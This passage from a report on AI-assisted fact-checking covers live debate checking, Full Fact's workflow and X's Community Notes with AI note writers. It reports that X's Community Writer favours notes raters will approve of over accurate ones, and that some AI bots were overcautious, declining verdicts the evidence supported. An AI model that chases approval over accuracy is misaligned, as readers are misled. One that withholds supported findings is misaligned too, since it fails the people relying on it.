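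The model did much worse with poor evidence than with none. Without evidence, it could rely on its training data, which probably covered many of these older claims. Given three loosely related passages, its verdict may have been, reasonably, that they didn't settle the question. The problem is with basic search rather than with the model. The 81% is also no guide to how well the model would do in a debate, where a politician may cite a figure published that morning.

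Models do much better on recent events when they have a good search engine. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested commercial chatbots on 150 questions a day about emerging news for 14 days. Average accuracy was 88.1%, and the best four were above 90%. Gemini 3 Flash got about 1 in 22 questions wrong, and GPT-5 about 1 in 7. Answering a clear question about the news is easier than judging a politician's loaded sentence, so these figures are closer to an upper limit on accuracy for claims in a debate.

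*LiveFact* (2026) tested models on claims about current news, giving them evidence that contradicted the false ones. GPT-5.2 correctly labelled 83.24% of 1,390 false claims. It erred mainly by declining to call claims false even when the evidence was clear. For a newsroom, this is better than wrongly calling claims false, because an editor can investigate an undecided claim but can't easily withdraw a false accusation. With newer models, a newsroom could probably do somewhat better today, provided its search is good.

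### How errors combine

All of these tests start from a clean written claim, but in a live broadcast the earlier steps add errors of their own. The earlier estimate that about 77% of claims would get through gave every step the same 95% accuracy. The following figures, also invented, are more plausible, and multiplying them again assumes that errors at different steps are independent:

| Step | Share handled correctly |
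|---|---|
| Transcription | 0.95 |
| Speaker | 0.95 |
| Selection | 0.85 |
| Evidence | 0.80 |
| Verdict | 0.87 |

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.87 ≈ 0.53

Of 100 check-worthy claims, the system would publish 53 without an error, publish 32 with at least one error, and miss 15. So about 63% of the published results would be error-free, even though every step was at least 80% accurate.

The independence assumption is doubtful, because a heated exchange is hard to transcribe, attribute and interpret. As many as 80 of the 100 claims could be handled correctly throughout if the same ones failed at every step, since the weakest step would set the limit. The number would fall to 42 if each step failed on different claims. A mistake also doesn't always make the verdict wrong, because a misheard word may not matter and a system with two labels will sometimes guess correctly from the wrong evidence.

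The calculation is more useful for deciding what to improve. Raising the evidence step from 0.80 to 0.90 would bring the total from 53 claims to 60, while raising transcription from 0.95 to 0.99 would bring it only to 56. The weakest step has the most room for improvement, and the published tests suggest that this is usually finding the evidence. When Pavlíček and colleagues moved from the small stores to the large ones, their system's accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points.

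An editor who reviews the results can catch some of the 32 flawed ones, but won't see the 15 claims that the software never showed unless someone is also listening to the debate.

### What a fair live test would measure

No published test has followed a live system from broadcast audio to on-screen verdict and scored everything it produced. Such a test would need an event that took place after the developers had finished the software, so that neither the models nor the archive could contain the answers. Several fact-checkers would list the check-worthy claims before seeing any output, so that testers could identify the ones the system missed.

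To measure precision, the fact-checkers would also judge a random sample of everything the system displayed, including items its developers would have removed later. They would judge each item without knowing the system's verdict, and record whether the transcript, the speaker and the evidence were right. A correct verdict on a claim attributed to the wrong speaker should count as a failure. The test would report how long viewers waited for a typical result and for the slowest tenth.

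Results need to be compared with a simple baseline. In the AVeriTeC sample that Pavlíček and colleagues used, always answering "refuted" would have scored 66%, one point more than their system scored with the annotators' evidence. Usmanova and colleagues recommend testing on several subjects and reporting scores for each label. One system from the 2025 competition had a macro-F1 of 0.70 on biomedical claims and 0.31 on climate posts. Usmanova and colleagues also treat differences of less than about five points as unreliable, because human labels are often debatable. For a political debate, a separate error rate for each party would matter just as much.

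Such a test is feasible but laborious. To measure an accuracy of about 80% to within five points either way, the fact-checkers would need to judge roughly 250 claims, more than six times as many as in LiveFC's verdict test. At three hours a claim, that is about 750 hours, or a month's work for a team of five. The claims should also come from several debates, because errors from the same evening tend to have the same causes.

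## Publishing during a broadcast

In the invented example above, about 63% of a live system's published results were free of errors. Whether that is good enough depends on who sees the results first. Journalists can keep them as a private list, write up a selection for a live blog or social media feed, or put labels on the screen. The delays in the table are rough, and the last column assumes the software transcribes the minister's "two hundred thousand homes" as "a hundred thousand".

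| Output | Delay | Effect of the misheard figure |
|---|---|---|
| Private list for journalists | Seconds | A journalist replays the audio and deletes the entry |
| Live blog or social media feed | A few minutes | An editor probably catches the error, or corrects the post later |
| Labels on the screen | Seconds, or none if the broadcaster delays the programme | Every viewer sees the minister wrongly accused of inventing a figure |

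A private list carries the least risk of a public mistake, but a journalist reading it may stop listening to the debate and miss claims that the software didn't pick up.

A live blog can include the speaker's name, the exact words, the figures and a link to the source. But it reaches only the people who follow it, and a post about housing may appear after the candidates have moved on to hospitals. A label on the screen reaches people who would never look up a fact-check, including the speaker's supporters, but if the label is wrong, a later correction misses anyone who has switched off.

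### How Full Fact covers a debate

Full Fact uses a private document of earlier checks to produce its public feed, so much of the work happens before the event. More than a dozen fact-checkers and volunteers kept the document up to date during the 2024 election campaign. Reading all 22,785 words at 240 words a minute would take about an hour and a half, longer than the first debate between Sunak and Starmer. To find an earlier check during a broadcast, a fact-checker has to remember it, search for it or get an alert from the software.

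During the debate, the four to ten fact-checkers work in a second shared document, where each claim that might be checkable has its own row. One person fills in the rows using the AI transcript. The team looks first at claims the software flags as possible repeats. Several fact-checkers investigate and mark the claims worth publishing, and the editors choose from those. Normally at least two people besides the writer read each item before it is published.

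Most items are short posts for X and Bluesky, but the team sometimes writes longer paragraphs for live blogs, including those of other media organisations. A social media manager publishes the posts, sometimes with video, and follows online discussion of the debate. Another colleague looks for chances to ask politicians or their staff for a correction. For a full article, Full Fact gives the speaker a right of reply where appropriate, which is hard to do while the speaker is on stage.

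The team published about 20 posts on the hour-long debate between Sunak and Starmer. If the two men made claims as fast as LiveFC counted them in the American presidential debate, they made about 460, and the posts covered roughly one in twenty. PolitiFact's 30 checks on the American debate covered a similar share of the 691 claims LiveFC found. A feed with this much human review can cover only a small selection of claims, so a reader who sees no post about a claim can't conclude that it was right.

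The routine also needs a lot of people. Full Fact covered nine debates and other television events during the campaign and covers Prime Minister's Questions most weeks, but it doesn't always have the staff to prepare as it would like. Software can still help organisations start live work. When Full Fact introduced its tools to 25 Arabic-speaking fact-checking organisations, many started monitoring events live for the first time, and they have published more than 200 articles about claims they found with the tools.

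### Squash's trials with labels on the screen

Duke University's Squash was the most ambitious attempt to show fact-checks directly to viewers. The design became one of the hardest problems in the project, though Adair had expected it to be simple, with PolitiFact's rating dial popping up beside the speaker.

The team began testing the idea in 2018 (Adair, 2019, *Beyond the Red Couch*). Sixteen people watched videos of State of the Union speeches by Barack Obama and Donald Trump while fact-checks of some statements appeared on the screen. They loved the idea and wanted it on television, but the design often confused them. Some didn't understand the ratings, and others assumed that a statement must be true if no fact-check appeared. The second misunderstanding is more worrying, since most of the statements had not been checked.

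A debate caused difficulties that a speech by one person did not. Each label stayed up for 15 seconds to give people time to read it, and in that time the candidates might have made two more claims. LiveFC counted 7.7 claims a minute in the 2024 debate, or about two every 15 seconds, which fits this estimate. When the candidates traded competing claims, a single fact-check could be relevant to both. Adair gives the example of a "False" rating that appears after Biden and Trump have each said something about immigration, leaving viewers to guess whose statement it refers to.

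Squash also showed old checks of similar statements rather than new checks of what the speaker had just said. The team couldn't guarantee that the statements matched, so it labelled each pop-up "Related fact-check". The label was accurate, but viewers had to decide whether the old verdict still applied. If the old check was of the minister's housing figure from two years ago, few viewers could work out within 15 seconds that "False" applied to a different year.

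Systems that check the new statement itself, such as LiveFC, avoid the problem of related claims but still need to make clear whose words they are checking. A label could name the speaker and quote a few words: "Minister, 'more than they ever did': disputed. Best year under the last government: 210,000." Viewers can read about that much while following a debate. Christopher Guess, Squash's lead technologist, expected them to be cooking, using their phones or minding children while they watched. A web system could let viewers pause the video to read a check, an option Duke's team considered.

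The team planned a larger test with about 500 people recruited online. A third would see a fact-check summary with PolitiFact's "True" icon, a third would see it with the word "True", and the rest would see only the summary. Participants would then report how interested they were in using such a tool. The test could show which format people liked, but not which they understood. Because all the ratings were "True", the test also couldn't show how people react when a label contradicts a politician they support.

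### How the timing of a correction affects people

Two well-known experiments compared corrections given at different times, though both used written text rather than television. In *The Promise and Peril of Real-Time Corrections to Political Misperceptions*, Garrett and Weeks (2013) had 574 American adults read a text containing false statements about electronic health records. Some saw corrections as they read, some saw them after an unrelated three-minute task, and some saw none.

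Immediate corrections worked slightly better overall, but only because of people who were already inclined to reject the false statements. People whose opinions the false statements supported distrusted the source more when the correction appeared immediately, and ended up with much the same beliefs as people who had seen no correction. If viewers react the same way, an instant label on the minister's boast would mostly persuade people who already doubted the minister.

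Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing Matters When Correcting Fake News*, tested whether the timing of a correction affects how well it lasts. In two experiments with 2,683 people in total, participants read true and false headlines with a "true" or "false" tag shown before, during or after each one. A week later they rated the accuracy of the same headlines without tags. Those who had seen tags after the headlines misjudged 25.3% fewer than people who had seen no tags. The reduction was 8.6% for tags shown during reading and 5.7% for tags shown before. If people without tags misjudged 40 headlines in 100, for example, tags shown afterwards would reduce that to about 30, and tags shown during reading to about 37. This may be because people remember a correction better once they have formed their own opinion.

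In this experiment, "after" meant immediately after each headline. The closest equivalent on television is a label that appears when the speaker finishes the sentence, so a delay of a few seconds may do no harm. A broadcaster that delays the whole programme to gain time for checking might do better to show the label when the speaker has finished than while they are talking. But television viewers can't stop to take in the label, as headline readers can, because they are already hearing the next claim.

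Some broadcasters present the results after the debate instead. Moldova's public broadcaster, Moldova 1, planned daily debates from 21 to 26 September 2025, before that month's parliamentary election. Experts checked the candidates' statements in real time, then analysed them in a live session the channel called a "Checkathon", according to Radio Moldova's *Fact-checking at the heart of Moldova 1's election debates* and its report on the first evening, *Election debates on Moldova 1 TV*. Neither account mentions software. Live fact-checking was new to Moldova in 2024, when a coalition of Romanian and Moldovan organisations checked a first round of debates, according to EDMO's *Republic of Moldova before elections* (2024).

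A session after the debate gives experts time to explain a half-right claim and makes clear which speaker they mean, but it misses everyone who turns off the television when the debate ends. Neither experiment tested a gap of an hour or more, so they don't show whether viewers who stay would remember the corrections better or worse.

### Factiverse and its customers

Factiverse originally designed its software for fact-checking in newsrooms, launched it in the summer of 2023 and added live checks of political debates in 2024. Factiverse (2023) describes itself as a spin-off from a research project that ran at the University of Stavanger from 2016 to 2019 and names Vinay Setty as its founder. Setty, one of LiveFC's two developers, is now Factiverse's chief technology officer, according to the University of Stavanger's *AI Talks*. His co-founder and the chief executive, Maria Amelie, is a former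 technology journalist. The company was founded in 2021 and has no more than ten employees, according to *Factiverse*, a profile on the jobs site of the Norwegian start-up incubator StartupLab. Most public information about its products comes from the company itself or from customers it quotes.

Gaute Kokkvoll, head of product at Factiverse, said in Autentika's *Fact-checking in the age of AI* (2024) that the live service began with a request from a Danish fact-checking organisation, and that the company built a basic version within days. He didn't name the organisation, but it was probably Tjekdet, which tried LiveFC during the European election that summer. Kokkvoll claimed 95% accuracy and said the organisation could monitor a debate with one or two people instead of six.

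The 95% almost certainly refers to the accuracy of the transcript, not of the verdicts. Kokkvoll made the claim while talking about transcription, and a customer quoted by Business Norway, a government-backed site that promotes Norwegian companies, also said the transcript was almost 95% accurate. LiveFC's verdicts were correct for only 28 of 38 test claims. The same customer said the tool picked up claims that a team of five had missed, which is better evidence of what it is good for.

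In June 2025, Amelie said that Factiverse was working with NRK, Norway's national broadcaster, to analyse television debates and radio programmes in real time before that September's election, as Alston reports in *From Stateless Teen to Tech Founder*. Because the interview took place before the election, it isn't evidence of how well the system worked on the night. Amelie also said the system identified a thousand checkable statements for the 2025 Czech parliamentary election, according to the National Press Club's *Norwegian Startup Helps Media Outlets Identify Disinformation* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how many verdicts were right. The Kyiv Independent, a Ukrainian news outlet, used Factiverse's data from the Czech media to decide which stories about Ukraine and Russia to research further.

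Amelie also told Alston that Factiverse doesn't use generative AI, which she said tends to invent facts. That seems to conflict with the company's other work. LiveFC uses the language model Mistral-7b to rewrite claims and write search questions, and IRCAI's *Factiverse* entry, based on a March 2025 list from the London School of Economics, includes a tool called Factiverse GPT. Her statement may be true of the models that select claims and judge evidence, which are smaller and trained for one task. In an interview with the French telecoms company Orange, Factiverse claimed that its technology outperformed GPT and Mistral models at spotting check-worthy claims. The company's own research has since found that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 do this better than its production classifier on debate sentences.

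Factiverse's live tool words its verdicts cautiously, calling a claim "supported" or "disputed" instead of true or false. Amelie says it can also show whether a source leans left or right and how far to trust it. Kokkvoll gives youth crime in Norway as an example of why this matters, since the answer depends on the data and the age group. For the minister's sentence, a journalist could see the national statistics and the government's press release side by side and decide which deserved more weight.

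The newer product, Gather, also evaluates claims, but is designed for use after the event. It monitors YouTube channels, podcasts and political broadcasts in more than 110 languages. When a new video appears, Gather sends subscribers a report that lists each claim with its speaker, the time and an evaluation against outside sources. Business Norway promises results within minutes, a searchable archive and more time for work that needs human judgement. It also says that more than 25 European newsrooms use Factiverse's technology.

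Gather therefore offers more than a list of claims, but its output goes to a newsroom or an analyst, who can ignore a bad evaluation before anyone else sees it. Factiverse may still sell live checks, since StartupLab lists LiveFact, a tool for verifying claims in live broadcasts. Viestimedia, a Finnish publisher, has built the technology into the software its journalists already use, which suits a system that is better at finding claims than at judging them.

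### The dispute over human review

Full Fact and Mike Caulfield disagree about how much of the judging should be left to people. In February 2025, Full Fact said it uses generative AI for questions whose answers are in the text, such as who is making a claim or whether two claims mean the same thing. It never asks a model whether a claim is true, because it believes no model can answer reliably. It promises to always keep human experts involved, partly to limit bias and invented facts but mostly because it considers AI far inferior to human reasoning.

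The argument about reasoning is much weaker now than it was then, but the argument about errors has better support. In a trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Most of the models it asked accepted an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real. Some chatbots gave correct answers days later, often citing Full Fact's articles. Those answers depended on a person checking the claim first, and they came far too late for a debate.

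The trial isn't a direct test of live fact-checking software. The count of 39 errors is hard to interpret without the number of questions, and a chatbot answering a member of the public may search less carefully than a system built to check claims. RealTiCheck, which is such a system, did much better on claims less than a day old, for which published checks probably didn't exist yet.

Caulfield argued in November 2026 that AI-first fact-checking had already arrived. His agent checked 82 photographs overnight, including one that supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying the video game *San Andreas*. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind the children, a detail a human checker could easily have missed. The Xbox version didn't reach North American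 shops until June 2005. The agent concluded from this evidence that the scene was fabricated.

The agent also handled a claim that was partly true. A post with a picture of John F. Kennedy having a back brace fastened claimed that the brace had caused his death. The agent found that Kennedy did wear a brace, but that a medical review described its role in his death as disputed. Because the agent couldn't read SynthID, an invisible watermark in some AI-generated images, Caulfield tested the picture for it himself. The test took about thirty seconds and showed that the picture was made or edited with AI.

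These results mark rapid progress. In an earlier post, Caulfield had said that Deep Background, his instructions for checking claims with chatbots, was "a bit iffy on images", like all language models. But he tuned the new agent on a couple of hundred examples, judged its work himself and published no error rate. Many of the checks also relied on older fact-checks of the same or similar pictures. The agent also had no deadline. If it checked the photographs one at a time for eight hours, each took about six minutes, during which debaters would make another 45 claims. That is too slow for on-screen labels but might be fast enough for a live blog or a report the next morning.

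Caulfield writes that the agent's work "requires human validation". He expects fact-checkers to thrive and predicts that by mid-2027 all of them will be supervising a largely automated process. Full Fact also wants a person to approve every result, but it disagrees with Caulfield about who should investigate first. Full Fact's software finds claims for people to investigate, whereas in Caulfield's process the software reaches a verdict and a person then checks it.

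Suppose a newsroom has 100 claims to check, and each takes a person three hours, or 300 hours in all. If software drafts the verdicts and a person spends two minutes checking each one, the work takes less than three and a half hours. Now suppose that 12 of the drafts are wrong, roughly the rate at which professionals disagreed with RealTiCheck's "supported" verdicts at its strict setting, and that the reviewer catches and discards half of those. The newsroom publishes 94 verdicts, and 6 of them are wrong. On a social media feed, that might be acceptable in exchange for covering far more claims. On national television, six false verdicts in an evening would be a disaster for the broadcaster, which may also be legally liable for them.

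The reviewer might also catch fewer than half of the errors. The trained phoneticians in Harrington and colleagues' study missed transcription errors, and a fluent verdict with links to sources could mislead a fact-checker in the same way. Verum Signal already relies less on review than Caulfield proposes, since it publishes its ratings first and says it reviews only the flagged ones.

Some claims also need more review than others. If a politician repeats something that journalists have already checked, a reviewer only has to confirm that the words and the year match. If the verdict rests on one official figure, the reviewer can open the source and compare the numbers in a minute or two. Comparisons such as the minister's "more than they ever did" need more care, because the verdict depends on which years and which homes the checker counts. For those, the software could show the evidence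 but hide its own verdict until the reviewer has reached one.

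## Checking posts on a platform

Posts are already in writing and come with an account name, so only those with video need transcription or diarization, two error-prone steps in checking a broadcast. But there are far more items to check. LiveFC found 691 claims in a 90-minute debate. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on X's fact-checking programme, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that users gave some sign of doubting about 24,000 posts a day in June 2026.

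Pictures and video also matter more. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) sampled English-language posts on which people had written corrections, and only 35% were text alone. To check a genuine photograph with a false caption, someone has to find out where the picture first appeared.

A correction lasts longer on a platform than on television. Squash's labels stayed on screen for 15 seconds, while a Community Note stays under the post for everyone who sees it afterwards. A note can also give an explanation instead of a one-word rating. If the minister posted the boast about housing, a note could read "Builders completed 198,000 homes last year. The best year under the previous government was 210,000", with a link to the statistics. That would correct the comparison without calling the whole sentence false.

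### How X decides which notes to show

Volunteers write notes of up to 280 characters with a link to a source. Other volunteers rate each note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software records as 1, 0.5 and 0. A simple majority would favour whichever political side had more raters, so X uses a method called matrix factorization to find notes that people with different viewpoints both like. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives the core formula:

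predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall average, i_u is how generous rater u tends to be, f_u is the rater's viewpoint, and f_n is the note's slant. The last term, i_n, is how helpful the note is after allowing for all of these. The software infers viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, without any data on raters' politics, and in practice they line up with left and right. Every hour it estimates the values that best reproduce the actual ratings. X displays a note if i_n is at least 0.40, f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note meets several smaller conditions.

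Suppose two notes on the minister's post each get 100 ratings, 80 helpful and 20 not helpful. Government supporters have a viewpoint of +1 and opposition supporters −1, and μ + i_u is 0.3 for everyone.

- Note A gets 50 ratings from each side, and 40 of each 50 are helpful. The average is 0.8 on both sides, so viewpoint explains nothing. The model sets f_n to 0 and i_n to 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.
- Note B gets 80 helpful ratings from opposition supporters and 20 unhelpful ones from government supporters. The model can reproduce every rating with i_n = 0.2 and f_n = −0.5, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.

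Note A passes and note B fails, although equally many people liked them.

The example leaves out a penalty that pulls every score towards zero, as if each note started with about nine extra ratings that added no support:

i_n ≈ r × k / (k + 9)

where k is the number of ratings and r is the score the note would reach with unlimited ratings of the same kind. For note A, r is 0.5. With 10 ratings it would score only 0.26, and it would need 36 to reach 0.40.

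The penalty stops a handful of friends from getting a note displayed, but it also holds back good notes that few people see. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 undisplayed notes that met every other main condition. About a third had ratings good enough to pass if they had received more like them, but 69% of the older notes in this group received no further ratings after three days. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) find that notes are also delayed because the model gives all raters equal influence on a note's quality score.

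Laprevotte proposes displaying a note when its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes that X has already displayed. On past data, this rule would have displayed 35,945 notes that X did not. Recruited judges rated these notes about as highly as the ones that only X's rule displayed. When both rules accepted a note, the proposed rule would typically have displayed it 0.9 hours sooner.

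### How an AI writer produces a note

X has let automated accounts submit notes since September 2025. X supplies the posts in four feeds, based on how many users have asked for a note or shown doubt in other ways, such as by asking X's chatbot Grok whether a post is true. Miller and colleagues' figures for June 2026 show the trade-off between the feeds:

| Feed | Posts a day | Median age of a post on arrival | Share of posts with a displayed human note that the feed included |
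|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | 10 hours | 24% |
| Large | 2,308 | 10 hours | 53% |
| XL | 6,489 | 9 hours | 70% |
| XXL | 24,389 | 3 hours | 73% |

The largest feed is the fastest and covers the most, but most of its posts don't need a note. X therefore opens the larger feeds only to bots with a good record. New bots submit 50 trial notes, at least 95% of which must have working links. The notes must also score well enough on ClaimOpinion, a model that predicts whether raters will think a note answers the claim without adding opinion. A bot may then submit 50 notes a day once the number of its notes displayed, minus the number rejected, reaches 10% of all the notes it has submitted, and 500 a day once it reaches 20%.

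Li and Bakker's bot is the best documented of these writers. It first collects the post's text, time, any images or video stills, and the post it replies to. A Grok model then searches the web and X for sources from left, centre and right, and reads the replies to see whether people are treating the post as a joke. Next, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini decides whether to write a note, with instructions not to when unsure. The bot classified 29.0% of posts as not needing a note and 6.9% as lacking enough evidence. If GPT-5 mini decides to write a note, it drafts one using only the sources found, and software checks the links, the length and the ClaimOpinion score. The note then goes to human raters, labelled as AI-written.

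The evidence test was sometimes too strict. Of the posts for which the bot found too little evidence, 12.2% later had a note written by people that X displayed. People wrote notes on 94% of the sports posts in this group, so the evidence often existed and the bot's search had missed it.

X runs a larger system, the Community Writer, which is also open source. It predicts which posts are likely to get a displayed note, drafts several versions and rejects most of them. In four weeks of June 2026 it drafted notes on about 240,000 posts, submitted about 40,000 and had about 3,600 displayed. It checks ratings every minute and can delete a note after as few as three ratings if the note seems likely to fail. This saves volunteers' time but gives the first few raters a lot of power. The system also learns from what raters have liked, so it favors notes that raters will approve of, which aren't necessarily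 accurate.

### Whether AI notes are better than human ones

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li and Bakker's bot published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. On average, left-leaning raters found 79.6% of AI notes and 68.1% of human notes helpful, compared with 89.6% and 76.8% for raters in the centre and 73.1% and 67.5% for right-leaning raters. The difference was smaller when the same person rated both kinds of note on a post. In 71.0% of those comparisons the person rated the notes equally, in 15.8% they rated the AI note higher, and in 13.2% they rated the human note higher.

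The AI notes' advantage varied by medium and topic. The table shows this advantage in points on a scale from 0 to 100, for a rater at the political centre.

| Type of post | All posts | Posts that also had a human note |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 12.7 | 11.4 |
| With images | 10.8 | 10.4 |
| With video | 8.6 | 7.7 |
| Health and medicine | 17.0 | 11.7 |
| Conspiracy theories and pseudoscience | 14.5 | 15.9 |
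| Politics and elections | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| Wars and foreign affairs | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| AI-generated content | 3.1 | 1.6 |

The estimates for individual topics are imprecise, and chance could explain the advantage on AI-generated content. The bot had no reverse image search and, like Caulfield's agent, couldn't read the SynthID watermark. It did best on topics with many authoritative sources, such as medicine.

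Although the AI notes had better ratings, X displayed only 13.1% of them, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. The bot had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The typical AI note collected 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the typical human note, so the penalty described above lowered the AI notes' scores.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that opposes stricter regulation of content moderation, got the opposite result. Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, analysed 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, of which 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes, more than double the human rate. The two studies are easier to reconcile side by side:

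| Comparison | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Purnell: displayed, out of all notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Purnell: rated helpful, out of notes that reached a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Li and Bakker: displayed, on posts their bot chose | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Li and Bakker: displayed, when both kinds appeared on a post within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |

Human notes were displayed twice as often in Li and Bakker's sample as in Purnell's. One likely reason is that X's users had already flagged the posts in Li and Bakker's sample, and such posts probably attract more raters. Purnell's human notes cover every kind of post, including many about cryptocurrency scams, and they come from occasional writers as well as dedicated ones, whereas bots must pass an entry test. Much of the gap between bots and humans in Purnell's data may therefore come from differences in the posts and writers.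 The fairest comparison, within an hour, shows no clear difference in display rates, although it covers only 405 notes.

Both studies found that AI sometimes wrote notes on posts that didn't need them. In Purnell's data, half of the "not helpful" ratings on AI notes included this reason. One note correctly explained where a cartoon character in a meme came from but missed that the post was a joke.

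The Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) was more cautious. It examined eight AI accounts that together wrote 5–10% of the notes displayed each day, and found no obvious difference in quality between AI and human notes. Its data was early, and AI accounts' monthly output grew from 1,656 notes in October 2025 to 8,109 the following February, by Purnell's count. Quality also varies a lot between bots. In Purnell's data, only 31.6% of one bot's decided notes and 46.2% of another's were rated helpful, well below the human average.

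CJR also looked for factual mistakes, while the other two studies rely mainly on ratings, which measure whether people found a note helpful. One bot's note implied that Donald Trump's presidency had ended for good in January 2021. Raters kept that note off the site, but unpublished drafts can still spread. In October 2025 a bot drafted a note wrongly claiming that a video of a "No Kings" protest in Boston dated from 2017. X never published the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted.

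Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of displayed notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, but those notes predate AI writers. Nobody has published an equally careful check of the AI-written notes that now make up much of what users see.

### Who writes the notes now

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Nobody outside X knew who ran most of them. In June, Purnell warned that a few unidentified operators could introduce a consistent bias, or remove a large share of the notes by stopping.

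In the autumn, X itself turned out to be the main operator of AI note writers. After the Community Writer was published, DiResta (2026) reported in *Briefing* that six accounts using it wrote more than 90% of all AI notes in September and 55% of all the notes X displayed. X had set up Community Notes partly to stop deciding for itself what was misleading. Its own software now writes most of the corrections users see, although volunteers can still reject them.

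Miller and colleagues stress that the Community Writer uses the same public interface as other bots, under the same limits. DiResta, a researcher who has followed election rumours for several election cycles, points out that X still has the advantage of running its own models and searching its own posts without paying for access. X's bots don't succeed more often than the other leading bots. Counting deleted notes, about 9% of the notes from X's bots are displayed. Their share comes from writing many notes and writing them early. On posts that another bot also covered, X's bots wrote the first AI note about nine times in ten.

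AI notes add coverage. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. In June 2026, 42% of posts with a displayed note had only AI notes, and 30% had only human ones. Miller and colleagues infer from the absence of a human note that people were satisfied with the AI one, but those people may also have missed the post or not had time. Purnell found that the number of human notes held roughly steady through March 2026, so the bots hadn't driven people away by then. Half the displayed notes now depend on a handful of closely related models, so a type of error those models share could recur across thousands of posts without a competing note to correct it.

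### What a late note still achieves

Laprevotte cites research showing that displayed notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post. Purnell found a median of about six hours between writing a note and the verdict, for AI and human notes alike. The figures are compatible because the 26 hours also include the wait before anyone writes a note, and a few very slow cases raise the average. A note on a clip from an evening debate will often appear the next day. That is too slow to be live fact-checking, but faster than professional fact-checkers managed in the 2022 US midterm elections, when the typical check came four days after a false story first appeared.

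In research that Miller and colleagues cite, reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another study found that notes roughly doubled the odds that authors would delete misleading posts. But Laprevotte cites findings that about 80% of a post's engagement has usually happened before a note appears. Suppose a post would get 10,000 reposts without a note. If a note appears after 8,000 of them and cuts the rest by 46%, it prevents 920 reposts, or 9% of the total. If it appears after 2,000, it prevents 3,680. This delay may explain why Community Notes had only a limited effect on overall engagement with misinformation as X introduced it, even though individual notes work well.

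Faster drafting shortens only part of the delay, because even a note written within minutes has to wait for people to rate it. Among posts that also had a note from another writer, the Community Writer wrote the first surviving note on 60%.

A late note still reaches everyone who sees the post afterwards, including journalists who look it up. Mehrotra (2026), in *X could soon alert you when a post you liked or reposted*, reported in July that X was also working on direct alerts for people who had liked, replied to or reposted a post before it received a note. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *X will DM users about Community Notes updates*, X appears to have already done this. An alert can correct a person's belief, but by then the post has already spread.

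### Posts that never get a note

Most notes never appear. DiResta reports that 88% are waiting for more ratings, a share that has hardly changed in three years. Laprevotte cites a finding that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never have one displayed. Readers can easily take the absence of a note as approval, as some viewers of Squash did when no fact-check appeared.

Many of these notes have too few ratings. More than half of the waiting notes in Miller and colleagues' data had fewer than 10, the practical minimum for display. Writing more notes doesn't solve this, because the same volunteers would have to rate those too. Purnell suggests sending raters first to notes by writers with good records, and estimates that this could nearly double the number of displayed AI notes. The estimate assumes that notes with few ratings are as good as those with more, which may be too optimistic.

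Other notes fail because the two sides don't agree, and more ratings can't fix that. Requiring agreement from both sides makes displayed notes credible to both, but it also keeps notes off the posts that divide them most. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes the results of a bot she built to check claims about the 2026 midterm elections. One example is the claim that officials had rigged the vote count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, the state's governor and law enforcement officials disputed it, and people and bots submitted notes, but none were displayed.

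Her bot also had trouble finding evidence. Many state and local government websites block bots, so hers often could not use an election official's announcement until a journalist reported it, though a person could have read it on the official's own page.

In February 2026, X also introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to volunteers' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts. The notes improved with revision, especially when a suggestion challenged the draft's main claim. X still displayed them less often than notes written only by people or only by AI, largely because too few people rated them. But most were on posts that had no other notes, so even a low display rate adds some coverage.

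Meta also requires agreement between people who usually disagree, according to its *Community Notes*. Laprevotte reports that Meta published only 6% of proposed notes and concluded that the system was too slow and too easy to manipulate to extend to more countries.

### Checks inside publishing software

The same steps can run before publication, in the program where a journalist writes. The Finnish publisher Viestimedia uses Factiverse's technology this way. The software knows who wrote the text, has minutes instead of seconds to check it, and shows its results only to people who can still change it. If a reporter writes that the government built more homes than its predecessor ever did, the software can show the historical table next to the sentence. The reporter can then fix any error, so the newsroom doesn't have to publish a correction.

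X offers note writers a narrower version of this by letting bots get a ClaimOpinion score for a draft before they submit it. The score predicts how raters will react, so a well-phrased note with a wrong figure could still score well.

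## Tools that check for one person

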